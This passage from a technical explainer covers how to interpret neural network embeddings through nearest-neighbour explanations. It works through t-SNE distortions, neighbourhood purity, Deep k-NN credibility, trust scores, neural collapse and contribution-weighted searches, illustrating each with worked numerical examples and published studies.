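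In step 4, each pair of dots behaves as if joined by a spring, which pulls them together if they are too far apart for their pᵢⱼ and pushes them away if they are too close. The divergence penalises separating similar instances much more than placing dissimilar instances side by side. If a pair has p = 0.1 and the map gives it q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, to the total. If a pair has p = 0.01 and the map gives it q = 0.1, its own term is slightly negative, and the only penalty comes from the probability it takes from other pairs.

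The formula in step 3, 1/(1 + d²), compensates for the map having less room than the embedding. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. An earlier version of the method used a bell curve, exp(−d²), on the map as well, and the dots crowded in the middle. Similarity falls to a twentieth of its maximum at a distance of 1.7 under the bell curve, but at 4.4 under the new formula. Examples that are moderately far apart in the embedding can therefore end up much further apart on the map, which opens gaps between the groups.

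UMAP works on similar principles. According to de Bodt and colleagues, it differs mainly in using a stronger attraction between neighbours, which makes its clusters more compact and pronounced.

### Reading the finished map

Standard t-SNE gives every dot a position but provides no formula for placing a new one. To mark an instance from outside the dataset, an analyst usually adds it and reruns the whole calculation, which can shift the other dots. Some variants avoid this by learning a fixed rule that converts inputs into positions. *Ptolemy* (2026), a system for mapping data analyses, uses such a variant of UMAP so that an analysis stays in the same place whenever someone returns to it.

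Different settings can also produce very different maps of the same data. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) computes 500 maps and offers the user 25 that differ as much as possible. This is useful for exploration, but users are as free to pick a persuasive map as they are to pick a persuasive layer or k in a neighbour search.

t-SNE and UMAP mostly preserve local neighbourhoods. When de Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, t-SNE preserved local structure best. The methods that preserved the overall layout best were principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, and multidimensional scaling, which tries to match all the distances. A viewer should be careful with almost everything else on a t-SNE map:

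- The gap between two clusters does not measure how different they are. *Ptolemy* allows a reader to infer from a large distance that two items are unrelated, but not that they are twice as unrelated as two items half as far apart. A literature review, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), found that analysts commonly interpret distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve them.
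- Size and density are unreliable too. Because t-SNE adjusts σᵢ to the crowding around each example, a tight cluster and a loose one can cover the same area. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues mapped three artificial clusters with different densities, and t-SNE drew them almost identically.
- The axes have no meaning. Lai, Heiter and colleagues (2025), who propose in *InfoClus* to label groups on a map with the original attributes that distinguish them, point out that the method places dots freely and does not project them onto anything.

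One of the main reasons to draw a map is to see the borders between classes, but the map can seriously distort them. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. They warn that someone with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. An instance that is ambiguous to a network could similarly look like a typical member of one class.

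### False clusters and hidden ones

Maps can also show clusters that the data do not contain. *DRtool* (2025), which presents tools for verifying clusters, warns that t-SNE and UMAP often produce them. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2026) proves that a t-SNE map cannot show how strongly the data cluster, as measured by the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the score for the dataset is the average over all points. A score near 1 means the clusters are well separated, and a score near 0 means they are hardly separated at all.

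They prove that for any clustered dataset and any fraction ε, however small, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original score and which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. The proof relies on the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance in step 1 leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged. Each exponential is multiplied by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), and this factor cancels because it appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

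t-SNE can draw two clear clusters even when the points are almost equally far from one another. Suppose that all distances within two clusters are 1 and all distances between them are 4, which gives a silhouette score of 0.75. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.87 and lowers the score to 0.007, but t-SNE can still draw the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues give an example of this kind. They also constructed a counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 cells that has much weaker clusters but looks essentially the same on a t-SNE map.

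The theorem shows that clear gaps on the map are not enough to rule out such weak clustering, but it doesn't show that any particular network's embedding is so weakly clustered. The inflated dataset may need almost as many dimensions as it has points, and hidden layers are usually much narrower. Adding a constant keeps the distances in the same order, so the neighbour list for the selected instance would not change. The distances beside the list would reveal the weak clustering, because the examples from the other cluster would be hardly any further away than the nearest neighbours.

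t-SNE can also make the opposite error and draw real clusters as a single blob. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the average position of the 400, the clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, the points are all roughly equally far from one another, and most are closer to the centre than to each other. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the dataset, and t-SNE drew the dots around it. They chose this point to disrupt the map, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The effect also appeared in real text data, where adding 220 such points to the embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles halved the map's silhouette score.

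t-SNE can also hide the fact that an example is isolated. Every example's neighbour probabilities sum to 1, however far away its neighbours are, so t-SNE pulls even an extreme outlier towards other points. Bergam and colleagues proved an upper limit on how isolated a point can look on any t-SNE map, and the points on their own maps looked far less isolated than this limit allows. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, while PCA kept most of them apart. Bergam and colleagues conclude that t-SNE is unsuitable for detecting outliers. Their preliminary tests suggest that UMAP has similar weaknesses, although adding a single point distorted its maps less.

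### When the map and the embedding disagree

A selected instance can therefore look surrounded by another class on the map even though its nearest neighbours in the embedding all belong to its own class. The map can also make an ambiguous instance look like a clear case. Suppose an instance is equally close to five cats and five dogs, and the cats are far from the dogs. The map may place the instance with the cats, although half of its nearest neighbours are dogs.

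This problem comes from the drawing, and is separate from the question of what to conclude when classes really are mixed in the embedding. Better software would not remove it entirely. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025), by the same three Columbia researchers, gives theoretical evidence that any method limited to a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs. *Ptolemy* treats closeness among near neighbours as reliable. That is reasonable if it means more reliable than the other things a map shows, but too confident as a claim about one particular dot.

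### Brain tumours on a t-SNE map

Faust, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing histopathologic deep learning classification and anomaly detection*, tested whether a map could help to classify new cases. They retrained an existing image network to recognise 13 classes of material on microscope slides from brain surgery. Five were tumour types, and the others included normal brain tissue, blood and surgical material. The researchers then used t-SNE to map the network's final hidden layer activations for 350 to 600 training tiles (small squares cut from the slides) per class.

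For each new slide, they added as many as 100 tiles that the network scored as likely to show disease, then ran t-SNE again. A tile received a class if at least 85% of its 25 nearest points on the map belonged to that class, and otherwise counted as an outlier. A statistical test on the tiles then gave the slide a single diagnosis, a short list of possible diagnoses, or "undefined".

Of 180 test slides, 147 had enough suspicious tiles to classify. The two methods gave these results:

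| Method | Correct | Wrong | No single diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class score from the network | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Position on the t-SNE map | 68% | 4% | 28% |

The map reduced the number of wrong slides from 23 to 6, partly because the procedure didn't have to give a diagnosis for every slide. When it gave a single diagnosis, it was right about 94% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the class scores were always used to give a diagnosis, and rejecting slides with low scores would also have avoided some errors. Faust and colleagues argue that such a cutoff is hard to choose in advance when unfamiliar diseases keep arriving. The map helped with one of these, a hemangioblastoma, a tumour type missing from the training data. Most of its tiles fell in the empty space between classes, and the procedure marked the slide as an outlier.

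This success is consistent with the Columbia warning about outliers. The 85% rule checks whether nearby points agree on a class, so it can catch a strange tile that lands between groups, but it would miss one that t-SNE had placed in the middle of a single class.

When Faust and colleagues repeated the procedure with PCA, it diagnosed only 13% of slides correctly and gave a list of possible diagnoses for 71%, because the classes lay too close together. They credit t-SNE's better result to its exaggerated spacing. That exaggeration may have made tiles easier to sort into classes, even though it makes the map poor evidence that the classes are separate. But they did not test the same 25-neighbour rule in the full hidden layer, so the improvement may come from consulting neighbours rather than from placing them on a two-dimensional map.

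A pathologist would also see cleaner borders between classes on this map than the network had produced. Before adding any test tiles, the researchers removed training tiles whose 300 nearest points on the map suggested a different class from their label. This was meant to exclude labelling errors and tiles with features of several classes, but those mixed tiles show where the classes overlap.

### Checking one instance against the embedding

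An analyst can check how far to trust the map around the selected instance by comparing the k neighbours found by the k-NN search in the full embedding with the k nearest dots on the map. The more examples the two sets share, the better the map preserves the instance's neighbourhood.

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues divide the number of examples the two lists share by the number of distinct examples across both. If k = 10 and the lists share six examples, they contain 14 distinct ones, so the score is 6/14, or 0.43. A score of 1 means the lists contain the same examples. Their tool averages the score over the whole map or over any group of dots the user selects.

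The selected instance needs its own score because the average can hide large differences between instances. In a well-known dataset of iris flowers, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues selected some flowers on the border between two species. The map preserved roughly their four nearest neighbours well, but did worse as k increased. Over the whole map, preservation was poor at small k and better at large k. Some of that improvement is automatic, since both neighbour lists eventually include the entire dataset.

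The score has no fixed pass mark, and Chatzimparmpas and colleagues recommend comparing it with scores across the rest of the map. Doing better than chance is too low a standard. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, two random lists of ten would share 0.01 examples on average, so three shared examples would be far better than chance, but seven of the ten dots nearest the instance on the map would not be among its ten nearest neighbours.

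The labels of the neighbours matter as well as how many of them the map keeps. If an instance sits in a large group of cats, the map may replace most of its neighbours with other cats without misleading the viewer about its class. But if an instance's ten nearest neighbours are nine cats and a dog in the embedding, and three cats and seven dogs on the map, the analyst should use the list from the embedding. Marking those ten examples on the map would show the viewer where t-SNE put them.

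## What mixed clusters do to the explanation

Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat", and its ten nearest neighbours are six cats and four dogs. The analyst found them in the full embedding, so no map has distorted the list. The four dogs do not fit the usual explanation, that the network classified the photograph as a cat because it resembles these examples. The photograph resembles the dogs by the same measure, and that is no reason to call it a cat. Leaving the dogs out would make the explanation look better but hide the problem, and a search limited to the predicted class, like the one behind the basketball display, leaves them out automatically.

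Closeness to these six cats and four dogs favours "cat" only slightly, so it can't account for the label on its own. The label may still be correct, since the readout could separate the cats from the dogs and put the photograph on the correct side.

### Measuring the mixture

Neighbourhood purity is the share of the k nearest neighbours with the most common label among them. Here it is 0.6. Label entropy also accounts for the other labels. It is H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, where p_c is the share of neighbours with label c. t-SNE applies the same formula to its neighbour probabilities.

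| Ten nearest neighbours | Purity | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cats | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9 cats, 1 dog | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 6 cats, 4 dogs | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 5 cats, 5 dogs | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 6 cats, 2 dogs, 2 frogs | 0.6 | 1.37 |

With two classes, entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, so six cats and four dogs are close to the most mixed result possible. The third and last rows have the same purity but different entropy.

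Neither measure depends on what the network predicted. If it had labelled the photograph "dog", the purity would still be 0.6. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) uses conformity, the share of neighbours that belong to the predicted class, which would be 0.6 if the network predicted "cat" and 0.4 if it predicted "dog". *Measuring the prediction difficulty of individual cases in a dataset* (Kwon, Greenberg and colleagues, 2024) lists a similar measure called k-disagreeing neighbors, the share of neighbours that do not belong to the case's own class. This measure requires a known label, so an analyst can use it to find difficult cases in a dataset but not to judge a new case.

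A purity figure means little without the class frequencies. If 90% of a dataset is cats, ten examples drawn at random will include nine cats on average, and about a third of such draws will be all cats. One dataset in Kwon and colleagues' experiments covers 7,043 telephone customers, of whom 5,174 stayed with the company and 1,869 left. Seven stayers among ten neighbours would be slightly fewer than expected by chance. Six leavers among ten would be much more informative, despite the lower purity, because a random draw would include at least six only about 3% of the time. A useful display shows each label's share among the neighbours beside its share of the whole dataset.

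### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Comparing the neighbours with a random draw is a low bar. It is more useful to know whether this much disagreement is normal for examples whose labels are known, and the Deep k-Nearest Neighbors method answers that. Papernot and McDaniel took the statistics from conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching error rates to a classifier's predictions. The procedure is:

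1. At every layer of the trained network, find the k training examples nearest to the selected instance x and collect their recorded labels.
2. For each possible label j, count the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity score, α(x, j).
3. Compute the same score for each example in a calibration set, using its recorded label. These examples played no part in training. Papernot and McDaniel used 750 or 850 of them.
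4. For each label j, compute the empirical p-value p_j(x), the share of calibration scores that are at least as large as α(x, j).
5. Predict the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the credibility of the prediction, and 1 minus the second-largest p-value is its confidence.

Suppose there is one layer, k = 10, and ten calibration examples have scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The photograph has six cat neighbours and four dog neighbours, so α is 4 for "cat" and 6 for "dog". Two of the ten calibration scores are at least 4, so p(cat) = 0.2. One is at least 6, so p(dog) = 0.1. The method predicts "cat" with a credibility of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.9.

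| Neighbours | p(cat) | p(dog) | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cats | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 cats, 1 dog | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 6 cats, 4 dogs | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 cats, 5 dogs | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The confidence of 0.9 is high because "dog" fits badly, not because "cat" fits well, so a viewer who saw only that figure would wrongly think the network had strong evidence for "cat". Even an exact tie gets a confidence of 0.8, though the neighbours give no reason to prefer either label. The statistical guarantee behind these figures is an average over many inputs, most of them easy, and may not hold for the ambiguous ones. For a mixed neighbourhood, credibility is more informative than confidence.

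Adding up the disagreements over all layers also hides which layers they came from. With four layers and k = 75, an instance with 60 disagreeing neighbours at the first layer and none later gets the same score as one with 15 at every layer. Disagreement in the first layer alone may only mean that the image looks unusual on the surface, but disagreement that persists to the last layer is more worrying, so an analyst should look at the counts for each layer as well as the total.

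The more serious weakness is that the score counts labels and ignores distance. Suppose a blurred photograph of a lorry is unlike anything in the dataset, fifty times as far from its neighbours as a normal photograph is. It still has ten nearest neighbours. If all ten are cats, its nonconformity for "cat" is 0. Every calibration score is at least that large, so its credibility is 1, the highest possible.

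### Results from 2018, and later tests

Strange inputs often have mixed neighbours, and their credibility is then low, as it should be. Papernot and McDaniel trained a network on handwritten digits and gave it NotMNIST, a set of letters from A to J in computer fonts. Credibility averaged 6%, while the softmax probability for the network's chosen label (the class score converted to a number between 0 and 1) averaged 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the averages were 9% and 31%. They also tested a network for photographed house numbers on pictures of animals and vehicles, where credibility averaged 15% and softmax probability averaged 52%.

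These percentages are not directly comparable, because credibility is lower than softmax probability even on normal inputs. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the digit classifier in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, and ordinary test digits had an average credibility of 66%. Softmax probabilities on such digits are nearly always above 80%. The fall from 66% to 6% is still steeper than the fall in softmax, so the 2018 conclusion holds, but the gap between 6% and 33% does not directly measure the advantage.

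Papernot and McDaniel used high credibility to find the mislabelled digits described earlier. The search also turned up some images that were ambiguous rather than mislabelled, including one that was probably a 5 its writer had corrected into a 0. Two house-number images were labelled with a neighbouring digit, partly cropped off at the left, instead of the digit in the centre. The search found no mislabelled traffic signs.

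Wallace and colleagues later applied the method to text and lost almost no accuracy. On a dataset of film reviews, one network scored 86.7% with its normal readout and 86.6% with neighbours. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, reports that researchers have since used conformity to adjust uncertain predictions and to find mislabelled examples. Sitawarin and Wagner found limits to using credibility as a filter. Rejecting every digit with a credibility below 0.1 lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.83% to 91.15%, and 28% to 43% of the images they had altered to fool the classifier still passed. Credibility did better than softmax, however.

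### Bringing distance back in

*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) fixes the problem with remote outliers by replacing the count with a sum of weights. Each training example has a weight of exp(−d²), where d is its distance from the selected instance. The nonconformity score for a label is minus the total weight of the training examples with that label. Ten cats at a distance of 0.5 have a total weight of 7.8, compared with 0.001 for ten cats at a distance of 3. The remote lorry would therefore have a high nonconformity score for every label, including "cat".

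To test this, Card and colleagues held out one of seven kinds of forest from a dataset of forest cover and trained on the other six. Their classifier and an ordinary softmax network both mislabeled nearly all the held-out cases as spruce and fir. The average credibility was 0.9 when derived from the softmax network's probabilities and 0.2 when derived from their classifier's distance weights. The classifier and the scoring method both differed, so using distance may not explain the whole gap. The benefit also varied with the data. When they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on other small photographs, the two sets of credibility scores were quite similar.

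The trust score is a simpler measure that works with any trained classifier. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define it as

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

Each distance is to the closest example of the class that remains after a filter removes a chosen fraction of each class's most isolated members. In the small dataset of cats and dogs used earlier, the nearest cat was 1.00 away and the nearest dog was 2.24 away. Without filtering, the trust score is 2.24 if the network predicts "cat" and 0.45 if it predicts "dog". A score below 1 means some other class is closer than the predicted one.

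The filter stops a single mislabelled dog among the cats from distorting the score of every cat near it. It measures how isolated an example is by the distance to the tenth-nearest example of the same class, so it may also remove real dogs of a kind with only a few examples in the dataset.

An outlier 50 units from the cats and 55 from the dogs has a trust score of 1.1, a warning that a label count would not have given. But a photograph 1.0 from the cats and 1.1 from the dogs gets the same score, and an outlier 5 units from the cats and 15 from the dogs gets a high score of 3. The display should still include the raw distances, because a ratio can't show how far away everything is.

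On five standard datasets of modest size, trust scores identified correct and incorrect predictions more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence did. On images they added little or nothing, and Jiang and colleagues describe their CIFAR-100 findings as "essentially a negative result". This is a serious limitation because explanation by example is most often applied to image classifiers. Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for the given features. This doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where the classes really overlap.

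### Finding out why the neighbours disagree

None of these scores shows why the neighbours have different labels. At least six problems can produce a mix of six cats and four dogs, and they need different responses. The easiest to rule out are those caused by the search itself.

A cluster may also be mixed because the distance measure is unsuitable. To check this, the analyst can repeat the search with cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance, or vice versa. If the dogs disappear, the mixture depended on the measure. Distance is especially doubtful for tables that contain categories because, as Kwon and colleagues point out, nobody can define it clearly there. They scaled numerical columns, such as how long someone had been a customer, to a standard deviation of 1, and turned each categorical column into columns of zeros and ones. Two telephone customers who pay by different methods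 are then √2, or about 1.41, apart in payment method, whichever methods they use. The search treats this as equal to a difference of 1.41 standard deviations in how long they have been customers, although no one decided that the two matter equally.

**The layer may be too early.** Computing purity at every layer will show whether the clusters become less mixed later. Early mixing can still be informative if it is unusual for that layer. Papernot and McDaniel found that, in the early layers of their traffic-sign network, the neighbours of images altered to fool the network had a greater number of different labels than the neighbours of normal images.

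The four dogs may be mislabelled, which someone who hasn't seen the recorded labels can check by labelling them again. If the dogs are in the training set, the network's own predictions are a poor check, because it may have memorised the errors. Scattered mistakes are unlikely to cause this much disagreement. If 5% of labels were wrong at random, four or more of ten neighbours would be mislabelled only about once in a thousand cases. If all four dogs turn out to be cats, the analyst should suspect a systematic error, such as one annotator who confused two breeds.

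A mixed cluster can mean that the selected instance is ambiguous. To check this, several people can label it independently. If they split as well, the six-to-four neighbourhood is an accurate description and the single label "cat" is misleading. Earlier research that Kwon and colleagues cite found overlap between classes to be one of the main causes of misclassification. Retraining won't help much with an ambiguous input, but a second photograph from another angle might.

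**A distinction the model has not learned.** Here people agree on all the labels, but the network's late layers still mix the two classes. One check is to measure how often the network confuses cats and dogs in held-out data. Another is to train a simple linear classifier to tell them apart from the embeddings alone. If the classifier succeeds on held-out examples, the layer contains the distinction but the distance measure obscures it. If it fails, the network has probably not learned the difference, perhaps because its training labels never required it.

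A cluster can be mixed because the instance belongs to a rare subgroup. Card and colleagues show a pair of wide-legged trousers that their model classified correctly but with little support from the training images, where most trousers have narrow legs. If a dataset contained only three wide-legged pairs, a search with k = 10 would also return seven other garments, some of which might be dresses. A list that starts with a few close neighbours of the same class, then changes class as the distance jumps, is a sign of a rare subgroup. Retraining with more wide-legged trousers in the training set would confirm the diagnosis.

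Several of these can occur at once. Card and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the titles of programming questions by topic. For a question about menus in Drupal, a website-building system, the three nearest training questions were all about Drupal, and each had a weight of 0.994. For "save data from editable division", labelled Ajax (a technique for updating web pages), the three nearest were labelled Matlab, Apache and Excel, with weights of 0.214, 0.133 and 0.130. These weights imply that the Ajax question was about sixteen times as far from its nearest neighbour as the Drupal question was from its own. The Ajax question's title is vague enough that a person might not guess its topic either. The Apache neighbour's label also looks doubtful, because that question was about moving data from Excel to Access with Java.

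### What a mixed neighbourhood reveals

Six cats and four dogs as nearest neighbours are a poor reason for the label "cat", but they tell an analyst something about the network. None of the ten is a frog or a lorry, so any uncertainty about this photograph is between cats and dogs. By collecting such mixtures over many instances, an analyst can see which pairs of classes the network places close together, whereas the usual table of errors shows only the pairs it has confused. The neighbours also reveal near misses, where the label was correct but examples of another class were almost as close.

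Showing the neighbours' predicted labels beside the recorded ones helps readers interpret the mixture. If the network labels all four held-out dogs "cat", it would probably mislabel another dog in the same neighbourhood too.

How much a mixture matters also depends on which classes are involved, which purity and entropy don't measure. When Card and colleagues trained a model to predict the star ratings of product reviews, its embeddings ran gradually from one star to five, although the training treated the ratings as unrelated categories. For an enthusiastic review, six five-star neighbours and four four-star ones would be unremarkable. If the four were one-star reviews instead, the entropy would be the same, but the mixture would suggest that the model had failed to detect something basic, such as sarcasm.

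Wallace and colleagues also used disagreement to estimate how much each word in a sentence matters to the prediction. They removed one word at a time and measured how far the conformity fell. A large fall means the word was keeping the sentence near training examples of the predicted class. They tried this on a dataset of sentence pairs in which certain words give away the answer. "Nobody", for example, tends to appear in sentences that contradict their partner, and it ranked as the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction. The method can miss important words, however. If a film review expresses approval in four different ways, removing any one hardly changes the neighbours, so no word appears to matter.

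### When the neighbours always agree

Pure neighbourhoods can also be uninformative. If training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the embeddings of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Papyan and colleagues described it in 2020. According to *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021), they observed that the spread within each class approaches zero relative to the distances between the class averages. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) gives the formal definitions. The class averages also move as far apart as possible, until they are all the same distance from one another. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle.

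Suppose collapse has gathered all the training cats within 0.001 of the point (10, 0) and all the dogs within 0.001 of (0, 10). A selected instance at (9, 1) is about 1.414 from every cat and 12.7 from every dog. Its ten nearest neighbours are all cats, which is accurate. But every cat in the dataset lies between 1.413 and 1.415 away, so which ten the viewer sees, and in what order, depends on differences in the third decimal place. The viewer may study the pose or colouring of these cats to find out why they were chosen, when a different ten would have served as well.

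Collapse can also hide ambiguity. Training pulls the training examples into tight clusters, but a new input can still land between them. An instance at (5.1, 4.9) is nearly halfway between the classes, at 6.93 from the cats and 7.21 from the dogs. All ten neighbours are cats, so purity is 1, entropy is 0, and credibility with one layer is 1. The trust score is 7.21/6.93, or 1.04, which is a clear warning that the instance is ambiguous. When classes have collapsed, the distance to the nearest example of another class is more informative than any number of extra neighbours from the same class.

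Classes in a fully collapsed embedding are equally spaced, so the distances between them no longer show which ones the network treats as similar. The average cat is as far from the average dog as from the average lorry. Comparing a mislabelled training example with its neighbours would also fail to reveal the error if the network had memorised it. A dog recorded as a cat would be placed among the cats, and its label would match theirs.

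Collapse makes neighbours a better guide to the prediction. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), a fully collapsed network assigns a new input x to the class k that minimises ‖f(x) − μ_k‖, the distance between the input's embedding f(x) and the class's average embedding μ_k. The nearest training examples then belong to the predicted class almost by definition. But the class average determines the label, and no single training example affects that average much.

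Real networks usually stop short of this. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, explain that the last layers cannot rearrange the embeddings they receive arbitrarily, so some spread within each class remains. The amount varies between networks and layers, and an analyst can measure it. *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) defines the class averages and the spread around them separately for each layer. A quicker check for one instance is to compare its first neighbour with its hundredth. If both belong to the same class and are almost equally far from the instance, the order of the neighbours means very little, and the analyst should try an earlier layer.

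## Whether similar examples are the reasons for a prediction

Even when all ten nearest neighbours carry the label that the network predicted, the network may not have predicted it because of them. To get from "near in the embedding" to "a reason for the prediction", an analyst has to argue something like this:

1. By the chosen distance, these examples are the closest to the selected instance.
2. That distance reflects what the readout uses, so close examples get similar scores for similar reasons.
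3. The network learned to respond in this way from these examples.
4. Therefore the network gave the selected instance its label because of these examples.

A k-NN search shows only that the neighbours are close to the selected instance. To say that the model made its prediction "because" of them, an analyst needs more evidence, and which evidence depends on what she means. She may mean that the instance shares its decisive features with the neighbours. She must then show that the distance tracks the readout, and she can use held-out examples as well as training examples. If she means instead that the neighbours caused the prediction, she must show that training on them affected it, which rules out held-out examples.

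### A confident prediction among examples of the other class

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, and the readout's score, s, is 100 times the second. The network assigns "positive" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and predicts it if s is above zero. The selected instance is at (0, 0.1), so its score is 10, and the network labels it positive with a probability of 0.99995. The dataset contains three other examples.

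| Example | Score | Label | Distance in the embedding | Distance after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.1) | −10 | negative | 0.20 | 20 |
| (1, −0.1) | −10 | negative | 1.02 | 20 |
| (5, 0.2) | 20 | positive | 5.00 | 10 |

With k = 2, both neighbours are negative, but the network predicts a different label with near certainty. An uncertain prediction therefore can't explain the disagreement here, although it could have in the earlier tumour example, where the readout also ignored one coordinate.

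The search has worked correctly. With a linear readout, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, the scores of two examples can differ by as much as the length of the weight vector times the distance between the examples. Here that is 100 × 0.2 = 20, which is the gap between the scores of 10 and −10. Close examples must have similar scores only if this product is small.

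Switching to cosine similarity doesn't reliably help. It ranks the positive example first, though with a similarity of only 0.04. But if the analyst subtracts the average of the three stored examples, (2, 0), as advised earlier, the positive example ranks last, with a similarity of −0.993, while the negative examples have similarities of 0.995 and 0.989.

In real networks, the nearest example's label usually, but not always, matches the prediction, because training adjusts the embedding and the readout together.

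### Weighting the search by contributions

Multiplying each coordinate by its readout weight fixes the problem in the constructed example. The weights are 0 and 100, so the selected instance moves to (0, 10), both negative examples to (0, −10) and the positive one to (0, 20). The positive example is now the nearest, at a distance of 10, while the negative examples are 20 away. The new coordinates are contributions that add up to the score, so two examples are close only if their scores are made up of similar contributions.

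The repair has two drawbacks. It places the two negative examples at the same point, because they differed only in a way that the readout ignores. A viewer might also see little resemblance between the selected instance and an example that lies five units away in the original embedding.

In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) pair a network with a k-NN system, its "twin", which searches the same dataset for cases with similar contributions. If several layers separate the chosen features from the output, no single weight connects a feature to the score, so they estimate the contributions with existing saliency methods, which trace a score back through the layers. DeepLIFT performed best of these methods in their tests.

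They measured how often the label suggested by the twin's neighbours matched the network's prediction on test inputs, after removing the training cases that the network had misclassified. Keeping those cases lowered agreement but hardly changed which weighting methods did best.

On seven tabular datasets, an unweighted search agreed with the network 91.1% of the time on average, and the twin with DeepLIFT agreed 99.0% of the time. Shin and Park's sensitivity weights, which are the same for every instance, gave 94.4% agreement. On images, the unweighted search in a hidden layer averaged 84.9% agreement and the twin 99.6%. The gap was widest, at 70.5% against 98.4%, when the features came from a pretrained network with 572 layers.

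Part of this agreement probably comes from how the contributions are calculated. When a network has a separate score for each class, Kenny and Keane calculate every example's contributions to the score of its own predicted class. Two examples on opposite sides of a boundary therefore have their features weighted for different classes, which tends to push them apart even if their embeddings are almost identical. This could not happen in their two-class networks for tables, which had a single score. On those four datasets, agreement rose from 94.7% to 98.3%, which is a smaller gain but a fairer measure of what the weighting achieves.

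*NObSP*, a preprint from September 2026, refines how the contributions are calculated. Different input features can have overlapping effects on the last hidden layer, so simple addition would count the overlap more than once. The method estimates how much each feature alone contributes to the score and puts the effects of combined features in a separate remainder. It then compares two inputs by the cosine similarity of their contributions to the predicted class. For image networks, the features are the channels of the last convolutional layer, which each respond to some visual pattern.

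The preprint compares this search with one on ordinary activations, using a ResNet-18 network and 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Among eight neighbours, mean purity rose from 0.654 to 0.713, but that figure is hard to interpret. *NObSP* formally defines purity as the share of neighbours whose recorded label matches the prediction. Yet it attributes the low scores to misclassified images, which have neighbours from the wrongly predicted class. Under the formal definition, such neighbours would raise purity. The explanation makes sense only if the calculation used the images' correct labels instead of the predictions.

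For an image of an Arabian camel that the network labelled correctly, the contribution search returned four camels, while the neighbours by activation included African elephants in similar surroundings. The network labelled a picket fence "space heater" with a confidence of 0.90. For that image, the contribution search returned four space heaters, whose grilles resemble the slats of a fence, while two of the neighbours by activation were picket fences.

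The space heaters arguably explain better what the network did, but they are less useful for judging whether it was right. When the network is confidently wrong, a search that follows the readout more closely will find examples that support the mistake more coherently. An analyst auditing a model should therefore show both lists.

### Rebuilding the instance from a mixture of examples

A list of neighbours, weighted or not, doesn't show how much of the prediction they account for. Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, put a number on this with a method called SimplEx. The user chooses a set of reference examples, the corpus, and SimplEx rebuilds the selected instance's embedding as a mixture of theirs. It looks for weights w₁, w₂, and so on, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, that make the residual as small as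 possible:

r = ‖h − (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …)‖,

where h is the embedding of the selected instance and h₁, h₂ and so on are the embeddings of the corpus examples. If r is zero, the mixture reproduces the embedding exactly. If r is large, no mixture of these examples comes close to the instance, and the user should not expect the corpus to explain it.

SimplEx assumes a linear readout, which most classifiers have if one ignores the final conversion of scores to probabilities. The score of a mixture is then the same mixture of the examples' scores. If two corpus examples score 8 and 4 for "cat" and have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the mixture scores 7. The residual also limits how wrong the mixture's scores can be:

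error in the scores ≤ ‖l‖ × r,

where ‖l‖ is the greatest factor by which the readout l can stretch a vector. The proof takes one line. The error is the readout applied to the difference between the embedding and the mixture, and that difference has length r.

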